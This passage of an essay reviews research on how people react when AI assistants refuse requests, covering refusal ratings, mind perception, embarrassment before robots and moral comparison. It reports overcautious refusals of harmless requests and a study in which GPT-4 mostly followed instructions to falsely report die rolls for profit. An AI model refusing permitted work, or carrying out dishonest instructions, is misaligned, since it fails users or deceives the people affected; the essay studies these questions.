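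This counts against the view that users punish moralising. If they did, some of the extra penalty should remain when the assistant moralises and then helps. But there were only 1,235 of these replies, and a general remark about gambling is hardly an accusation. An assistant that voices misgivings and then complies also resembles the obedient participant in the burglary game more than the rebel. If it is an actual refusal that makes people feel reproached, they may not mind hearing misgivings from an assistant that goes on to help.

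### When a refusal looks like a fault

Algorithm aversion, the preference for human judgment over a machine's, may also explain the dislike. People tend to lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistakes, and a refusal can look like a mistake. If a colleague won't write a joke for your boss's leaving card, you will probably assume she has a reason, but if an assistant won't, you may assume that a filter has misfired.

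People could then dislike a refusing machine more than a refusing person because they are less forgiving of what they take to be a malfunction, even if they don't feel that the machine looks down on them. This would also help explain why Chatbot Arena users judged ethical refusals of harmless requests harshly, since most people would consider those refusals errors.

Nahar and colleagues' results suggest that a few refusals don't lower people's opinion of the whole system. After the 18 questions, participants rated the AI on qualities such as friendliness, competence and trustworthiness. Systems that had refused two or four times scored about the same overall as the one that had never refused, and participants didn't think those systems' other answers were less accurate. But people with a strong need for definite answers rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher on a five-point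 scale.

This is only a partial test of algorithm aversion, because nobody rated a human who declined to answer the same questions. The participants also had no stake in the answers. Someone who needs a contract by five o'clock might judge the whole system more harshly after one refusal.

The researchers also asked whether people saw refusals as "a sign of failure", found them frustrating or felt disengaged by them. Separate answers to these questions could show whether users thought the machine was broken or were just annoyed with it. But the researchers combined six of their nine questions into a single score, which makes these reactions hard to tell apart.

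### Frustration, loss of control and resentment

A user unhappy with a refusal may be frustrated at not getting a result, but may also object to losing control. People expect to decide what a tool does, and a refusal takes away part of that decision. Psychologists call the urge to win back a freedom that seems under threat "reactance". Resentment differs from frustration and reactance because it is directed at the assistant itself.

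Suppose an assistant refuses to write a fake review. A user who is only frustrated will write it himself or get another program to do it, then forget about the refusal. A user who minds the loss of control should object just as much when the assistant cites a company rule as when it calls the review dishonest. A user who resents the assistant should mind the accusation of dishonesty more, and he may still be angry after he has his review.

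*Polite But Boring?* (2026), a study of how chatbots give feedback, includes complaints that seem to be about losing control. One participant found it strange that a chatbot would question a decision not to vote. Another felt imposed on because the chatbot "was not doing what I asked it to do." Others reacted differently to the same chatbot. Some called it rude or snarky, and some felt guilty.

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, a study mainly about how to word refusals, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people to rate frustration (feeling blocked, disappointed or annoyed) separately from disturbance (feeling bothered, hurt or distressed). A technical failure should mostly raise frustration. If a moral refusal of the same request also raised disturbance, that would suggest the user was reacting to more than a blocked goal, although a person can feel hurt without becoming hostile.

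Zheng and colleagues also gave each request a harmless or malicious motive, and this made almost no difference to how people reacted. Frustration would produce that result, because the user gets nothing either way. The result is weak evidence about self-threat, because participants had no need to feel guilty about a motive the study assigned them.

The measures in these studies can separate some of the reactions but not others:

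| Study | What the researchers measured | What it can distinguish | What it can't distinguish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasch | Votes after ethical and technical refusals | Dislike of any refusal from extra dislike of ethical ones | Loss of control from resentment |
| Kireyev | Whether users wrote again, and what they wrote | Giving up from trying again | The feelings behind either choice |
| Nahar and colleagues | Satisfaction with each reply, and an overall rating of the system | Annoyance with a refusal from dislike of the system | Moral from non-moral refusals, because they used no moral ones |
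| Zheng and colleagues | Frustration and disturbance | Feeling blocked from feeling hurt | Feeling hurt from feeling hostile |

Users' overall rating of the system looks like the most promising measure for detecting resentment, because people resent an agent, not a single reply. Nahar and colleagues found that non-moral refusals barely changed that rating. If refusing the same requests on moral grounds made people rate the system as less likable, frustration alone couldn't explain the drop. Researchers would still need a comparison with refusals that cite a company rule, to rule out loss of control as the cause.

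### How the reaction changes over time

Votes and single ratings record reactions just after a refusal. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, asked people who use AI for mental-health support what happened before the refusal and later on. They surveyed 53 people and interviewed six users and ten mental-health professionals. The six users could explain what a refusal meant to them, though they are too few to show how common any reaction is.

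The users' accounts begin well before the refusal. One man had read newspaper articles about people who befriended chatbots, and came to think of ChatGPT as a friend. Part of the appeal for another was that he found it easier to be honest with a machine, because he didn't have to worry about what anybody thought of him.

A man who thought of ChatGPT as a friend was furious when it refused him. He recalled thinking "How dare you?", because a friend was supposed to talk about everything. Another man, who valued honesty, mentioned that alcohol tired him more as he got older. The assistant replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He felt infantilised and began to wonder what would happen to the things he had told it. A woman who asked about a prayer ritual felt insulted when the assistant said it couldn't break curses for her. Another woman said blunt refusals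 made her feel ashamed, as though she had brought up something inappropriate.

Some users felt resentment as well as frustration: they were angry with the assistant for what it had done. Knowing that it was a machine didn't always prevent this. One user felt "kind of betrayed" when an assistant wouldn't help during an online argument, even though they knew the refusal came from safety rules.

Tang's users mostly felt that an ally had abandoned them or had started to treat them as a suspect, which isn't quite the resentment people feel towards a moral rebel. The actors in the burglary game disliked someone who had behaved better than they had. The woman who felt ashamed comes closest to self-threat, but her shame came from an apparent accusation, not from comparing her conduct with the assistant's. Many of the refusals were also about safety or medical advice, and contained no claim that the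 user was doing anything wrong.

Users directed some of their anger at the company behind the assistant. The woman who had asked about the prayer heard blunt refusals as a corporate message, and said that they hurt "like institutional carelessness". When an accountant won't sign the figures, the accountant is plainly the person to be angry with, but a user can be just as angry at an assistant's refusal while seeing the software as a mouthpiece for its makers. A questionnaire that asks only about "the AI" could miss this anger or attribute it to the wrong target.

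Users' reactions often changed later. The man who had felt he was losing a friend decided that ChatGPT had been right to tell him to seek help. He wished he had listened sooner, and said he was lucky to live ten minutes from a hospital. The user who had felt betrayed came to accept that the machine was only trying to be safe, but still felt that nobody could help.

The survey results weakly suggest the same softening. Users and professionals rated examples of refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, and gave them 3.49 for their short-term effects and 4.07 for their long-term effects. These are opinions about other people's experiences, so they don't show that anger usually fades, but they suggest that votes cast seconds after a refusal may make the hostility seem longer-lasting than it is.

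One of the professionals told Tang and colleagues that her clients get upset when she has to act on a risk of suicide, because they feel she has broken their trust. She said a therapist can hope to repair the relationship afterwards, but an AI might not be able to. The woman who had asked about the prayer switched to Gemini.

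## Do people expect a machine to look down on them?

A user can be furious with an assistant for letting him down without believing that it thinks badly of him. Anticipated reproach requires that belief. Meat-eaters who expect contempt from vegetarians assume that vegetarians form opinions about other people, but they may not assume even that much about software.

The accountant's colleagues might suppose that she thinks they are dishonest, that she minds working with dishonest people, and that she will tell her friends. This assumes she can form an opinion of someone, care about it and pass it on. She needs only the first of these abilities to judge them. If she thinks they are dishonest, she has judged them even if she doesn't mind and never tells anyone.

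### What kind of mind people see in a machine

Much of the research on mind perception builds on a survey reported in *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). Visitors to a website compared pairs of characters, judging, for instance, which was more capable of feeling pain. The 13 characters included a baby, a dog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. The 2,399 completed surveys covered 18 mental capacities, which fell into two groups. Experience included hunger, pain, rage and pride, while agency included thought, morality, memory, self-control and communication.

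Forming an opinion of someone's conduct seems to require thought and morality, and passing it on requires memory and communication. These capacities all belong to agency, while caring about what someone did probably belongs with experience. Respondents thought God had a lot of agency but little experience, and believers can feel that God judges them. So people may be able to feel judged by something without thinking it feels much.

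The robot Kismet had a similarly lopsided profile at a lower level. Survey respondents put its agency between a chimpanzee's and a five-year-old child's, and its experience about equal to a dead person's, according to the summary in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025).

It isn't clear that chatbots have done much to change this. Ladak and colleagues asked 975 Americans to rate 14 AIs and 12 other things, from rocks to corporations. Participants rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock, and they gave all 14 AIs less agency than an ant. Those agency scores are far below Kismet's, but the newer study measured agency by asking only about planning and self-control. On those questions Cicero, an AI that plays the strategy game Diplomacy, scored about the same as a human toddler and below an ant, so the score is a poor guide to who might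 disapprove of you.

Participants were more willing to see ChatGPT as a moral agent, rating it about the same as a cat. But the researchers had asked how wrong it would be for ChatGPT to harm a person, and how much it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. Those questions measure whether people would blame ChatGPT, not whether they expect it to blame them.

*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) comes somewhat closer. In 2023, a representative sample of Americans rated language models from 0 to 100, on average giving them 57.7 for thinking analytically, 42.8 for having their own motivations and 41.7 for understanding human values. An average in the low forties could mean that most people were unsure or that they disagreed sharply. When asked whether any existing AI was sentient, 18.8% said yes and 39.0% weren't sure. People attributed slightly more thinking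 and feeling to AI in general than in 2021, but the share who called some AI sentient didn't change significantly.

Those figures are three years old, and answers also depend on the question. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) cites a survey in which most Americans allowed at least some possibility that language models are conscious, which is much easier to agree to than saying that they are. Exposure may matter too. Ladak and colleagues mention an experiment in which people credited ChatGPT with more agency and experience after reading its replies to three short prompts. Someone in a long conversation with an assistant may therefore see more of a mind in it than a survey respondent looking at a picture and a two-sentence description.

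### Talking to a chatbot or a stranger

A more direct approach is to ask people how judgmental they expect a machine to be. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked participants to recall a recent emotional experience and consider sharing it with an AI chatbot or with another participant they didn't know. The 1,894 people in the analysis rated both partners and chose one.

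On average, participants expected the human to be more judgmental than the AI by 0.71 standard deviations. The gap was 1.17 standard deviations among the two thirds who chose the AI, but only 0.04 among those who chose the human, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The belief that machines don't judge is common but far from universal, and people who hold it tend to seek machines out. Those who chose the human may have expected no judgment from either partner, or some from both. If they expected judgment from both, a machine's refusal could feel to them much like a stranger's.

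In two of the three studies, participants then chatted for five minutes with a randomly assigned partner, either a human or an AI. Those who got a human found the listener much less judgmental than they had expected, by 1.02 standard deviations. The meat-eaters had similarly overestimated the vegetarians' disapproval. Ratings of the AI improved too, by 0.50 standard deviations. Part of the AI's advantage before the chats evidently came from participants overestimating how harshly a human would judge them.

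All the partners, human and AI, were told to be supportive, and most people don't feel guilty about having had an emotional experience. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, studied disagreement over moral questions, which is closer to what happens in a refusal. The 165 participants, including a control group, answered 18 dilemmas about whether to sacrifice one life to save several. In one group, each participant joined a video call with six people who were secretly working for the researchers. The six all gave the same answers, most of which participants would find objectionable. The participant answered aloud, then privately in writing.

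In that group, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, as people often hid their disagreement with the crowd. Two other groups heard a synthetic voice that they believed was an AI, and people who disagreed with it said so. Their spoken and written answers differed only 0.8% of the time when the voice just gave its answers, and 2.6% when it also gave reasons.

This is good evidence that a machine's disapproval worries people less than a group's, but six people are more intimidating than one voice of any kind, so comparing one person with one machine would be fairer. The researchers also interviewed some participants, but present the interviews only as illustrations. One participant who had faced the human group spoke of "fear of judgement" and of some kind of social punishment. Another, who had heard the AI answer without reasons, said, "Besides, what is AI going to do to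 me? A crowd might judge me."

That second interviewee thought the AI had no real opinion and no power to act on one. Yet when the synthetic voice gave reasons, participants moved towards its answers about as much as others moved towards the crowd's, and their private answers moved too. One participant said the AI had led them to think of a choice as murder. A machine can apparently make people doubt their moral judgment without making them fear its opinion. Monin counted this doubt as a separate injury from being looked down on.

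### Embarrassment at the pharmacy

Marketing researchers have studied fear of judgment because customers put off buying things that embarrass them. Pitardi, Wirtz and colleagues (2022), in *Service robots, agency and embarrassing service encounters*, interviewed 40 people about a recent embarrassing service encounter and asked how it would have felt with a robot instead of an employee. Most were relieved at the idea. A health consultant said that a robot wouldn't wonder what kind of crazy guy he was. A saleswoman suspected that physiotherapists blamed her weight for her bad knee, and was sure a robot "would not care". A lawyer liked the thought that robots wouldn't complain about him behind his back.

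After the interviews, Pitardi and colleagues ran two experiments, with 166 and 121 participants, in which people imagined visiting a clinic or a pharmacy. In *Robots do not judge*, Holthöwer and van Doorn (2022) ran a similar pharmacy experiment with 407 people and asked whether they felt judged as well as whether they felt embarrassed. The scores in the table run from 1 to 7.

| What the customer had to mention | What participants rated | Robot | Human |
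|---|---|---|---|
| Haemorrhoids, to a receptionist | Embarrassment | 3.97 | 6.05 |
| Gastritis, to a receptionist | Embarrassment | 3.07 | 3.80 |
| A genital fungal infection, to a pharmacist | Embarrassment | 2.97 | 4.09 |
| A sexually transmitted disease, to a pharmacist | Feeling judged | 2.77 | 4.10 |
| An ear infection, to a pharmacist | Feeling judged | 2.21 | 2.10 |

When the pharmacist was human, people who had to mention a sexually transmitted disease scored two points higher on feeling judged than people with an ear infection. When the pharmacist was a robot, the difference was about half a point. A robot apparently removes most of the extra discomfort, though perhaps not all of it. The remaining discomfort may not come from the robot, because the questionnaire asked about unfavourable evaluation "by others" and participants may have pictured someone in the queue.

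Pitardi and colleagues' pharmacy experiment also tested which part of a mind matters for embarrassment. They asked participants whether the pharmacist had agency, meaning it could think, plan, exercise self-control and form opinions, and whether it could feel emotions and sensations such as pleasure and pain. Lower ratings of agency, but not of emotion, statistically accounted for the lower embarrassment. This fits the idea that people fear an opinion even when they see little feeling behind it. But the link between agency and embarrassment was only just significant, and the emotion questions didn't mention contempt or disgust, so the experiment doesn't rule out that feeling matters too.

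People act on these expectations. Holthöwer and van Doorn offered 98 students a free product, which they could collect from a robot in one room or a person in another. Of those collecting the item that embarrassed them most, such as haemorrhoid cream or a sex toy, 75% went to the robot, compared with 32% of those collecting an innocuous item. The researchers also showed Facebook users an advertisement for online advice about obesity, and 1.26% clicked when it featured a robot adviser and 0.74% when it featured a human one.

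Experiments on disclosure mostly point the same way. Holthöwer and van Doorn cite earlier research in which people answered sensitive questions less honestly when the conversational agent asking them was more humanlike. *Tell me, what are you most afraid of?* (2023) reports a counterexample. Its 178 participants answered a chatbot's personal questions and said more about their greatest fear to a humanlike version than to a robotic one. This happened with one question out of several, so it may be chance. Or people may say more to a listener who seems to understand, even at some risk of being judged.

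### Does a less judgmental machine provoke less resentment?

Nearly all the machines in these studies were listening or serving, so the studies don't establish that people resent a refusing machine less because they expect less judgment from it. The robot pharmacist hands over the antibiotics without comment, and the customer can assume that it has no views on how he caught the disease. But an assistant that calls a fake review dishonest has expressed a view. The user may dismiss it as something the company programmed, or he may revise his idea of what machines do. In the emotional-support studies, five friendly minutes with an AI made it seem less judgmental than before, and an equally short unfriendly exchange might well make it seem more judgmental.

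Another experiment by Holthöwer and van Doorn comes closest to studying refusal. In it, 380 people imagined a human or robot host turning them away from a restaurant. In one version, the restaurant was full. In the other, they had forgotten to book, so the refusal also exposed their own small failing. The host then suggested another restaurant with the same owners. People who had forgotten to book were more willing to go there if the host was a robot, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. When the restaurant was full, whether the host was a human or a robot made no significant difference.

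This is what one would expect if a refusal hurts less when it comes from a machine, but only when people have something to be ashamed of. The effect is small, however, and the researchers didn't measure whether people felt judged by the host or disliked it. In another experiment, which they report only in outline, customers felt more loyal to a business after an embarrassing episode with a robot than after one with a person, and feeling less judged statistically accounted for the difference. Loyalty is closer to resentment than embarrassment is, though it concerns the business and not the robot. Forgetting to book a table is also not a moral failing, and the robot host wasn't refusing on principle.

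People can also be angry with a machine without suspecting it of having an opinion. Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2024) report in *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the experimental literature, that people react to machines' harmful mistakes with the same kinds of anger and blame they direct at humans. They even blame a self-driving car more than a human driver for a comparable crash. Yet they are less outraged when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does, and Bonnefon and colleagues suggest that this is because people suspect a human of meaning to discriminate. Anticipated reproach seems closer to the discrimination case, since it is also a suspicion about what someone is thinking. If so, doubt about whether the machine has a mind should weaken this form of resentment, though people could still resent the machine for other reasons.

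The expectation that a machine won't judge could backfire among people who turn to it for that reason. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025), one participant who hadn't felt judged by a chatbot compared the conversation to journaling with helpful prompts. One of the mental-health users whom Tang and colleagues interviewed had liked talking to a machine for much the same reason. Such users might feel that a moral refusal breaks an understanding they had with the machine, and it might hurt them more than the same words from a person whose disapproval they already expected. None of these studies tested this, but if it is true, a low expectation of judgment would reduce resentment before a refusal and increase it afterwards.

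On balance, the evidence suggests that people would resent a machine's refusal less than a human's. People largely imagine the reproach they expect from a moral rebel, and many seem disinclined to imagine it from a machine. It is hard to say how much weaker the reaction would be, since about a third of participants in the emotional-support studies chose a human and saw no difference.

### The people behind the machine

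A user who is sure that software can't think badly of him may still worry about the people who run it. The company may log the conversation, and an employee may read it if a filter flags it. A refusal could remind him of this, because it shows that something in the request triggered a safeguard.

Some evidence suggests that people feel differently in front of a machine when there is a human behind it. Pitardi and colleagues cite an experiment by Choi and co-authors (2014), in which remotely controlled robots caused more embarrassment than autonomous ones. Remote control is a stronger case of human presence than a log, because the operator is watching at the time, while a reviewer may never read the log.

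The interviewees in the embarrassment study thought a robot was more discreet than an employee during the encounter but less trustworthy afterwards. An engineer reasoned that an employee who had served a hundred customers that day would soon forget him, "but a robot does not forget". A teacher imagined a record showing that she had bought 200 condoms in a year. A retired 79-year-old woman preferred to discuss intimate matters with an employee she could trust not to pass them on.

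In the emotional-support studies, expectations about confidentiality split the same way as expectations about judgment. Shi and colleagues found that people who chose the AI expected it to keep their secrets better than a stranger would, by 0.51 standard deviations, while people who chose the human expected the stranger to keep them better, by 0.47. The second group may worry that other people could see what they tell a machine.

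Fearing a reviewer is different from expecting reproach from a moral rebel, though. The employee who reads the log hasn't been in the user's position and refused, so the user has no better-behaved peer to compare himself with. The user is afraid of being caught, and perhaps of losing his account. Any hostility towards the assistant would then resemble what people feel towards an informer, and it could be strong even in someone who thinks of the software as just a tool.

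An experiment could test whether users who dislike an assistant for refusing are mostly worried about the staff who might read the conversation. The assistant would refuse the same request in the same words, after telling some users that the conversation will be deleted at once and others that a member of staff may read it. If users disliked the assistant much less when they expected deletion, they had mostly been worried about the staff. Any hostility that remained would need another explanation. The test would work only if users believed the conversation would be deleted.

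## Does a machine that behaves well make people feel worse about themselves?

The copywriter who wrote a fake review may feel worse about herself when she learns that the office's AI system refused the same job, even if she is sure that the software has no opinion of her and that nobody will read its logs. This self-threat would come from comparing her behavior with the system's better behavior, and it doesn't require anyone to judge her. The people who thought less of themselves after reading about Tim, the student who signed a petition they had declined to sign, had no reason to think he had ever heard of them.

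No known experiment has tested this with a machine as the moral rebel, but the closest studies share parts of that design. In some, people work beside a robot that outperforms them. In others, a machine criticises what people did, or people use a machine to cheat.

### Why a peer's good conduct hurts

Reich and Teeny (2025), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?*, describe social comparison as a three-step process. A person picks someone to compare herself with, chooses a quality to compare, and uses the other's standing on that quality to estimate her own. Being outdone usually lowers her estimate, but only if the other seems at least moderately similar to her, which is why a jogger doesn't feel slow when a horse overtakes him.

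The quality also has to matter to her. In *Academic Social Comparison and Social Mindfulness*, comparing themselves with someone who did better academically made people feel more threatened. They also made less considerate choices towards strangers, although the differences in those choices weren't significant under stricter scoring. Most people care about being decent, so moral comparisons should easily meet this condition.

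When a peer facing the same choice refuses, such as a clerk with the same boss and the same rent to pay, people who complied also lose the excuse that nobody could have refused.

In *The Collusion Toward Moral Mediocrity*, the philosopher Schwitzgebel explains why he sees derogation as a way to defend a low standard. He thinks most people aim to be about as good as those around them. They fly, eat factory-farmed meat and slack off at work with an easy conscience as long as their friends do the same. If a few friends give these things up, everyone else has to make the same sacrifice or rank lower by comparison. He compares this to a class graded on a curve, where a student who wants only a B-minus has to work harder once her classmates start studying, though running them down would be easier.

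If this explanation is right, people will disparage only their peers, and so spare foreigners, people from very different walks of life and anyone they already regard as a moral hero. They will also disparage only sacrifices that they might be expected to make themselves. Someone who is terrified of flying loses nothing by not flying, so he has no reason to disparage a friend who gives up air travel for the climate.

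The prediction about sacrifice looks too strict. Signing Tim's petition would have taken a few seconds, and the rebel in the burglary game gave up little beyond the experimenter's goodwill, yet people who had acted differently disliked both Tim and the rebel. Schwitzgebel could reply that annoying an experimenter is a small sacrifice, but if sacrifices that small count, almost any good deed qualifies and the prediction rules out very little.

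### What this predicts for a machine

By Schwitzgebel's reasoning, an AI system that refuses should hardly threaten anyone. It isn't the copywriter's peer, and it gives up nothing by turning down the review. It doesn't have to overcome any wish to please the client, and its developers trained it to refuse such requests. Similarly, a drunk driver may hate a lock that tests his breath and won't let his car start, but he is unlikely to think the car is morally better than he is.

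*Comparing Human Ability with Generative AI* notes that the effect of a comparison depends partly on its diagnostic value, which is how much you can learn about your own performance from the other's. A colleague's refusal has high diagnostic value, while the breath lock's has almost none.

The software could still raise the standard indirectly. Schwitzgebel says a better-behaved peer makes us look bad to other people as well as to ourselves. If the copywriter's boss hears that the AI system wouldn't write the review, he may ask why she did. And if most copywriters come to rely on assistants that won't write fake reviews, the few who still write them themselves will stand out. She would then be comparing herself with other copywriters, though she might blame the software.

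### Do people compare themselves with machines?

People do feel worse about themselves when a machine seems more capable than they are. In *Who's Better?* (Yaar and Erel, 2025), people looked for target symbols printed on cubes while a robot did a similar task beside them. The robot seemed to do better than the participant, worse, or equally well. People working next to the better robot had lower self-esteem and less confidence in their abilities afterwards than the others, and they searched less accurately. They never interacted with the robot, so the effect didn't depend on it criticising them.

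Reich and Teeny found that comparison with machines can also make people feel better about their own abilities. In experiments with 6,801 participants in total, they showed people jokes, stories, poems and pictures and attributed the same work to either an AI or a human. People who thought an AI had made it felt more confident in their own creative ability, apparently because they considered AI a weak competitor. The effect was smaller for factual tasks, at which people consider AI their equal or better. According to Kellogg Insight, the magazine of Teeny's business school, people who thought a drawing was AI-generated also considered the illustrator less skilled.

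The effect of a machine's good conduct may depend on whether people think machines can be good at morality. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked American adults to rate moral evaluations written by humans and by GPT-4, without saying which were which. They rated GPT-4's reasoning better on almost every quality, including virtuousness and trustworthiness. People can evidently find a machine's moral reasoning superior, at least when they don't know its source.

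Knowing that a moral argument came from an AI may change how people compare themselves with it. One of the people Venerina and colleagues interviewed after their experiment on moral dilemmas said, "I am unquestionably superior to AI." Someone this confident could read a better moral argument from an AI without feeling outdone. Writing a good argument also differs from behaving well under pressure, since a philosophy lecturer may reason better than you about honesty and still submit false expense claims.

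A low opinion of machines might make the comparison worse. If the copywriter thinks software is incapable of morality, its refusal could be especially humiliating, since even the software wouldn't write the review. This is the opposite of what Schwitzgebel's account implies, and none of these studies tests it, because none compares people's own moral conduct with a machine's.

### When the refusal exposes the act

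People may feel worse about themselves without comparing themselves to the machine. The driver whose car won't start may realise for the first time that he was about to drive drunk. In the burglary game, a participant who had just accused the Black suspect could have felt just as ashamed if the rebel's words had appeared in a computer's error message. If learning that they did something wrong is what hurts people, anything that makes this clear could hurt them, whether or not it faced the same choice.

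A machine's good behavior can make people feel worse about themselves only if they take its stance as information about right and wrong. Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, argue that talking robots can influence human morality more than other technologies do. Elder, in *Robots, Rebukes, and Relationships*, describes research in which participants considered a harmful act and then saw a robot respond to an order to carry it out. The robot asked only a practical question, such as which of two computers it should destroy. Participants took this to mean that the robot thought the act was permissible, and afterwards found it more acceptable themselves.

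If a robot can make an act seem acceptable by not objecting, it might also make an act seem wrong by objecting. But people may be more willing to accept permission than criticism, especially criticism of something they have already done.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants discussed a real past conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds. One version of the AI was instructed to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable while remaining polite and empathetic. Compared with this version, a sycophantic AI, which tells users what they want to hear, left people less inclined to act considerately. Criticism from a machine therefore doesn't make people as stubborn as flattery does. Users weren't comparing themselves with an AI that had behaved better in the same situation, so if its criticism made them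 feel guilty, rivalry wasn't the reason. But because the AI was criticising them, it is hard to separate guilt about the act from discomfort at being judged.

Kim and Korman, in *Treading lightly toward behavior change*, tested how people would react to a robot that corrected them. The 151 participants imagined being Alex, an older white guest at a university banquet who hands his empty glass to Ben, a Black student there to receive an award, and asks him to take care of it. They then watched a video of a robot, presented as another guest at the table, responding to Alex. In the basic version, the robot said that Alex hadn't meant to offend but that Ben was the student receiving the award. In another, it added that the remark could make Ben feel unwelcome at the university as a Black person.

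Kim and Korman asked participants how comfortable they would be with the robot's response and how likely they would be to make a similar mistake. When the robot only corrected the error, the most uncomfortable participants thought they were less likely to repeat it. When it also described the harm to Ben, the most uncomfortable participants thought they were more likely to repeat it. Kim and Korman suspect the discomfort was mostly shame or regret after the plain correction, and mostly anger after the robot explained the harm.

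That would fit both sides of the argument. A machine could make people ashamed without being their rival, and it could also make them defensive, much as a moral rebel does. But the researchers didn't measure shame or anger. They also didn't control who felt uncomfortable, so the people who disliked hearing about the harm may have been less willing to change to begin with. Some may have been candid, since they had just learned how easily they could offend someone and might reasonably expect to do it again. Participants were also responding to an imagined mistake and predicting an imagined future, and none of them heard the same correction from a human guest.

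### Guilt and shame in front of a robot

People who behave badly near a robot seem to feel less guilty than people who do so near a human. In *Robot Presence and Human Honesty* (Hoffman, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2015), 60 people judged which half of a square contained more dots. In most rounds, one side paid ten cents and the other paid one cent, whatever the right answer was, so participants could earn more by lying. They worked alone, with an experimenter in the room, or with a robotic head that glanced around and sometimes looked at them. Neither the experimenter nor the robot could see their answers.

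The researchers measured cheating by how much more often people made errors that paid than errors that cost them money. That gap was 29 percentage points for people working alone and 20 for those with either a robot or the experimenter in the room. People who had been with the robot rated their guilt at 1.50 out of 7, compared with 2.42 for those who had been with the experimenter. These two groups cheated about equally, so the amount of cheating can't explain the difference in guilt. These results are fragile because each group had only around 20 people. The difference in guilt between the robot and experimenter groups was only just significant, and the difference across all three groups was not.

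Other work on robots and guilt is consistent with this. In studies for a doctoral thesis, Petisca found that people consider it wrong to be dishonest towards a robot but expect to feel little guilt about it, partly because the robot lacks human capabilities. De Melo and Gratch (2015) put a similar finding in the title of their paper, *People show envy, not guilt, when making decisions with machines*. If this contrast extends to moral conduct, the copywriter might mind that the software behaved better than she did but feel no guiltier about the review.

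However, none of these robots behaved better than the participant. They either watched or were the ones people might deceive. Someone who feels little guilt about lying to a robot may still feel guilty when a robot refuses to help him lie to a customer, because the customer is a person.

Elder thinks reduced shame could be useful. The paper draws on Confucian ethics, in which righteousness starts with the capacity for shame. A person who learns to be ashamed of the right things, such as breaking a promise rather than wearing cheap clothes, gradually learns to correct herself. Zhu and co-authors, whose work Elder discusses, propose that robots could help by rebuking people for wrongdoing, especially once they have built a long and friendly relationship. They also found that people liked robots more when the strength of the rebuke suited the offence.

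Elder contrasts this with evidence from teaching, where machines seem to help by provoking less shame. Students often take a teacher's criticism of an essay as a personal attack and revise very little. When they believed the comments came from an automated system, they rewrote much more and resented the criticism less. Language learners with a robot tutor made more mistakes early on but improved more in the long run, perhaps because they were less afraid of getting things wrong.

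Elder reconciles the two by comparing robots to cartoons of people. A robot can fill the role of teacher or friend without the history and suspected motives that make a real person's criticism painful. In the Confucian ideal, mature shame resembles standing before an imagined person of excellent character, rather than reacting to whatever the neighbours think. A simplified figure such as a robot may be closer to that imagined person than an irritable colleague is. On this view, a machine's refusal could make the copywriter reconsider the review without making her dislike the machine.

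The teaching examples are weak evidence for that conclusion, because a poor draft isn't a moral failing and the student can fix it before anyone grades it. A copywriter whose fake review has already misled buyers can't fix it that way. She has more reason to be defensive, and she could easily protect her self-image by blaming an oversensitive filter.

### Cheating through a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied people who delegate questionable acts to a machine. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so reporting a six paid six cents whatever the die showed. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others gave instructions to a program that reported for them.

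| How participants reported | What they had to do to cheat | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Enter a false number | 95% |
| By writing rules for the program | State which false number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| By choosing training data | Pick examples that contained false reports | About 50% |
| By setting a goal | Turn a dial from accuracy towards profit | About 15% |

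The shares were almost the same in an experiment with 597 people and in another with 801, where participants could choose whether to use the program. Köbis and colleagues argue that people avoid profitable lies partly because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest. A dial marked "maximize profit" lets them have the money without explicitly asking for a lie. Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, calls this "a convenient moral distance" in Neuroscience News' *When Machines Become Our Moral Loophole*.

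The vagueness of the instruction seems to matter more than the machine. When participants had to write their instructions in ordinary language, they asked language models and human agents to cheat on the die rolls about equally often. In a second game, about declaring income for tax, they wanted the machine to declare 82.9% of it and the human 85.0%, a small difference. Using a machine can also make people behave better, as *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found in a different kind of game.

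It isn't clear how a refusal by the machine would affect this moral distance. The person who turned the dial can say that he only wanted a good result and never asked anyone to lie. His self-image depends little on the request, so a refusal might not threaten it much, and he might even agree with the refusal.

But the distance depends on the machine filling in the dishonest part without comment. If it replies that earning more would mean reporting sixes that nobody rolled, it has said what he avoided saying. He must then give up the money or explicitly order the lie, and either way he can no longer be vague about what he wanted. The refusal could be a sharper reminder for him than for someone who had written the rule "report six every time" and knew exactly what he was doing. The Dutch students, who didn't turn against the refuser, were in a position more like the rule-writer's.

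Köbis and colleagues' experiments already include agents that disobeyed instructions to cheat. According to Neuroscience News, human agents followed 42% of the fully dishonest instructions in the die-roll task, even though they could earn a bonus by obeying, while GPT-4 followed 93%. The researchers also got language models to cheat less by adding a message that forbade false reports. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates may not hold for current ones. The disobedience also wasn't moral refusal in the full sense, since the agents reported the true numbers and didn't have to explain why.

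The paper reports what the agents did, but not how the people who told them to cheat felt about the agents that refused. An experiment could come close to filling this gap by telling these people that a human or a machine had refused on moral grounds, and paying them the same amount either way.

In a supplementary study, participants chose an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, and they picked fully dishonest machines more readily than fully dishonest humans. That suggests they would avoid a machine that refuses to cheat, but honest agents earned them less, so their preference may have had nothing to do with self-image.

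## Does it matter how the machine words its refusal?

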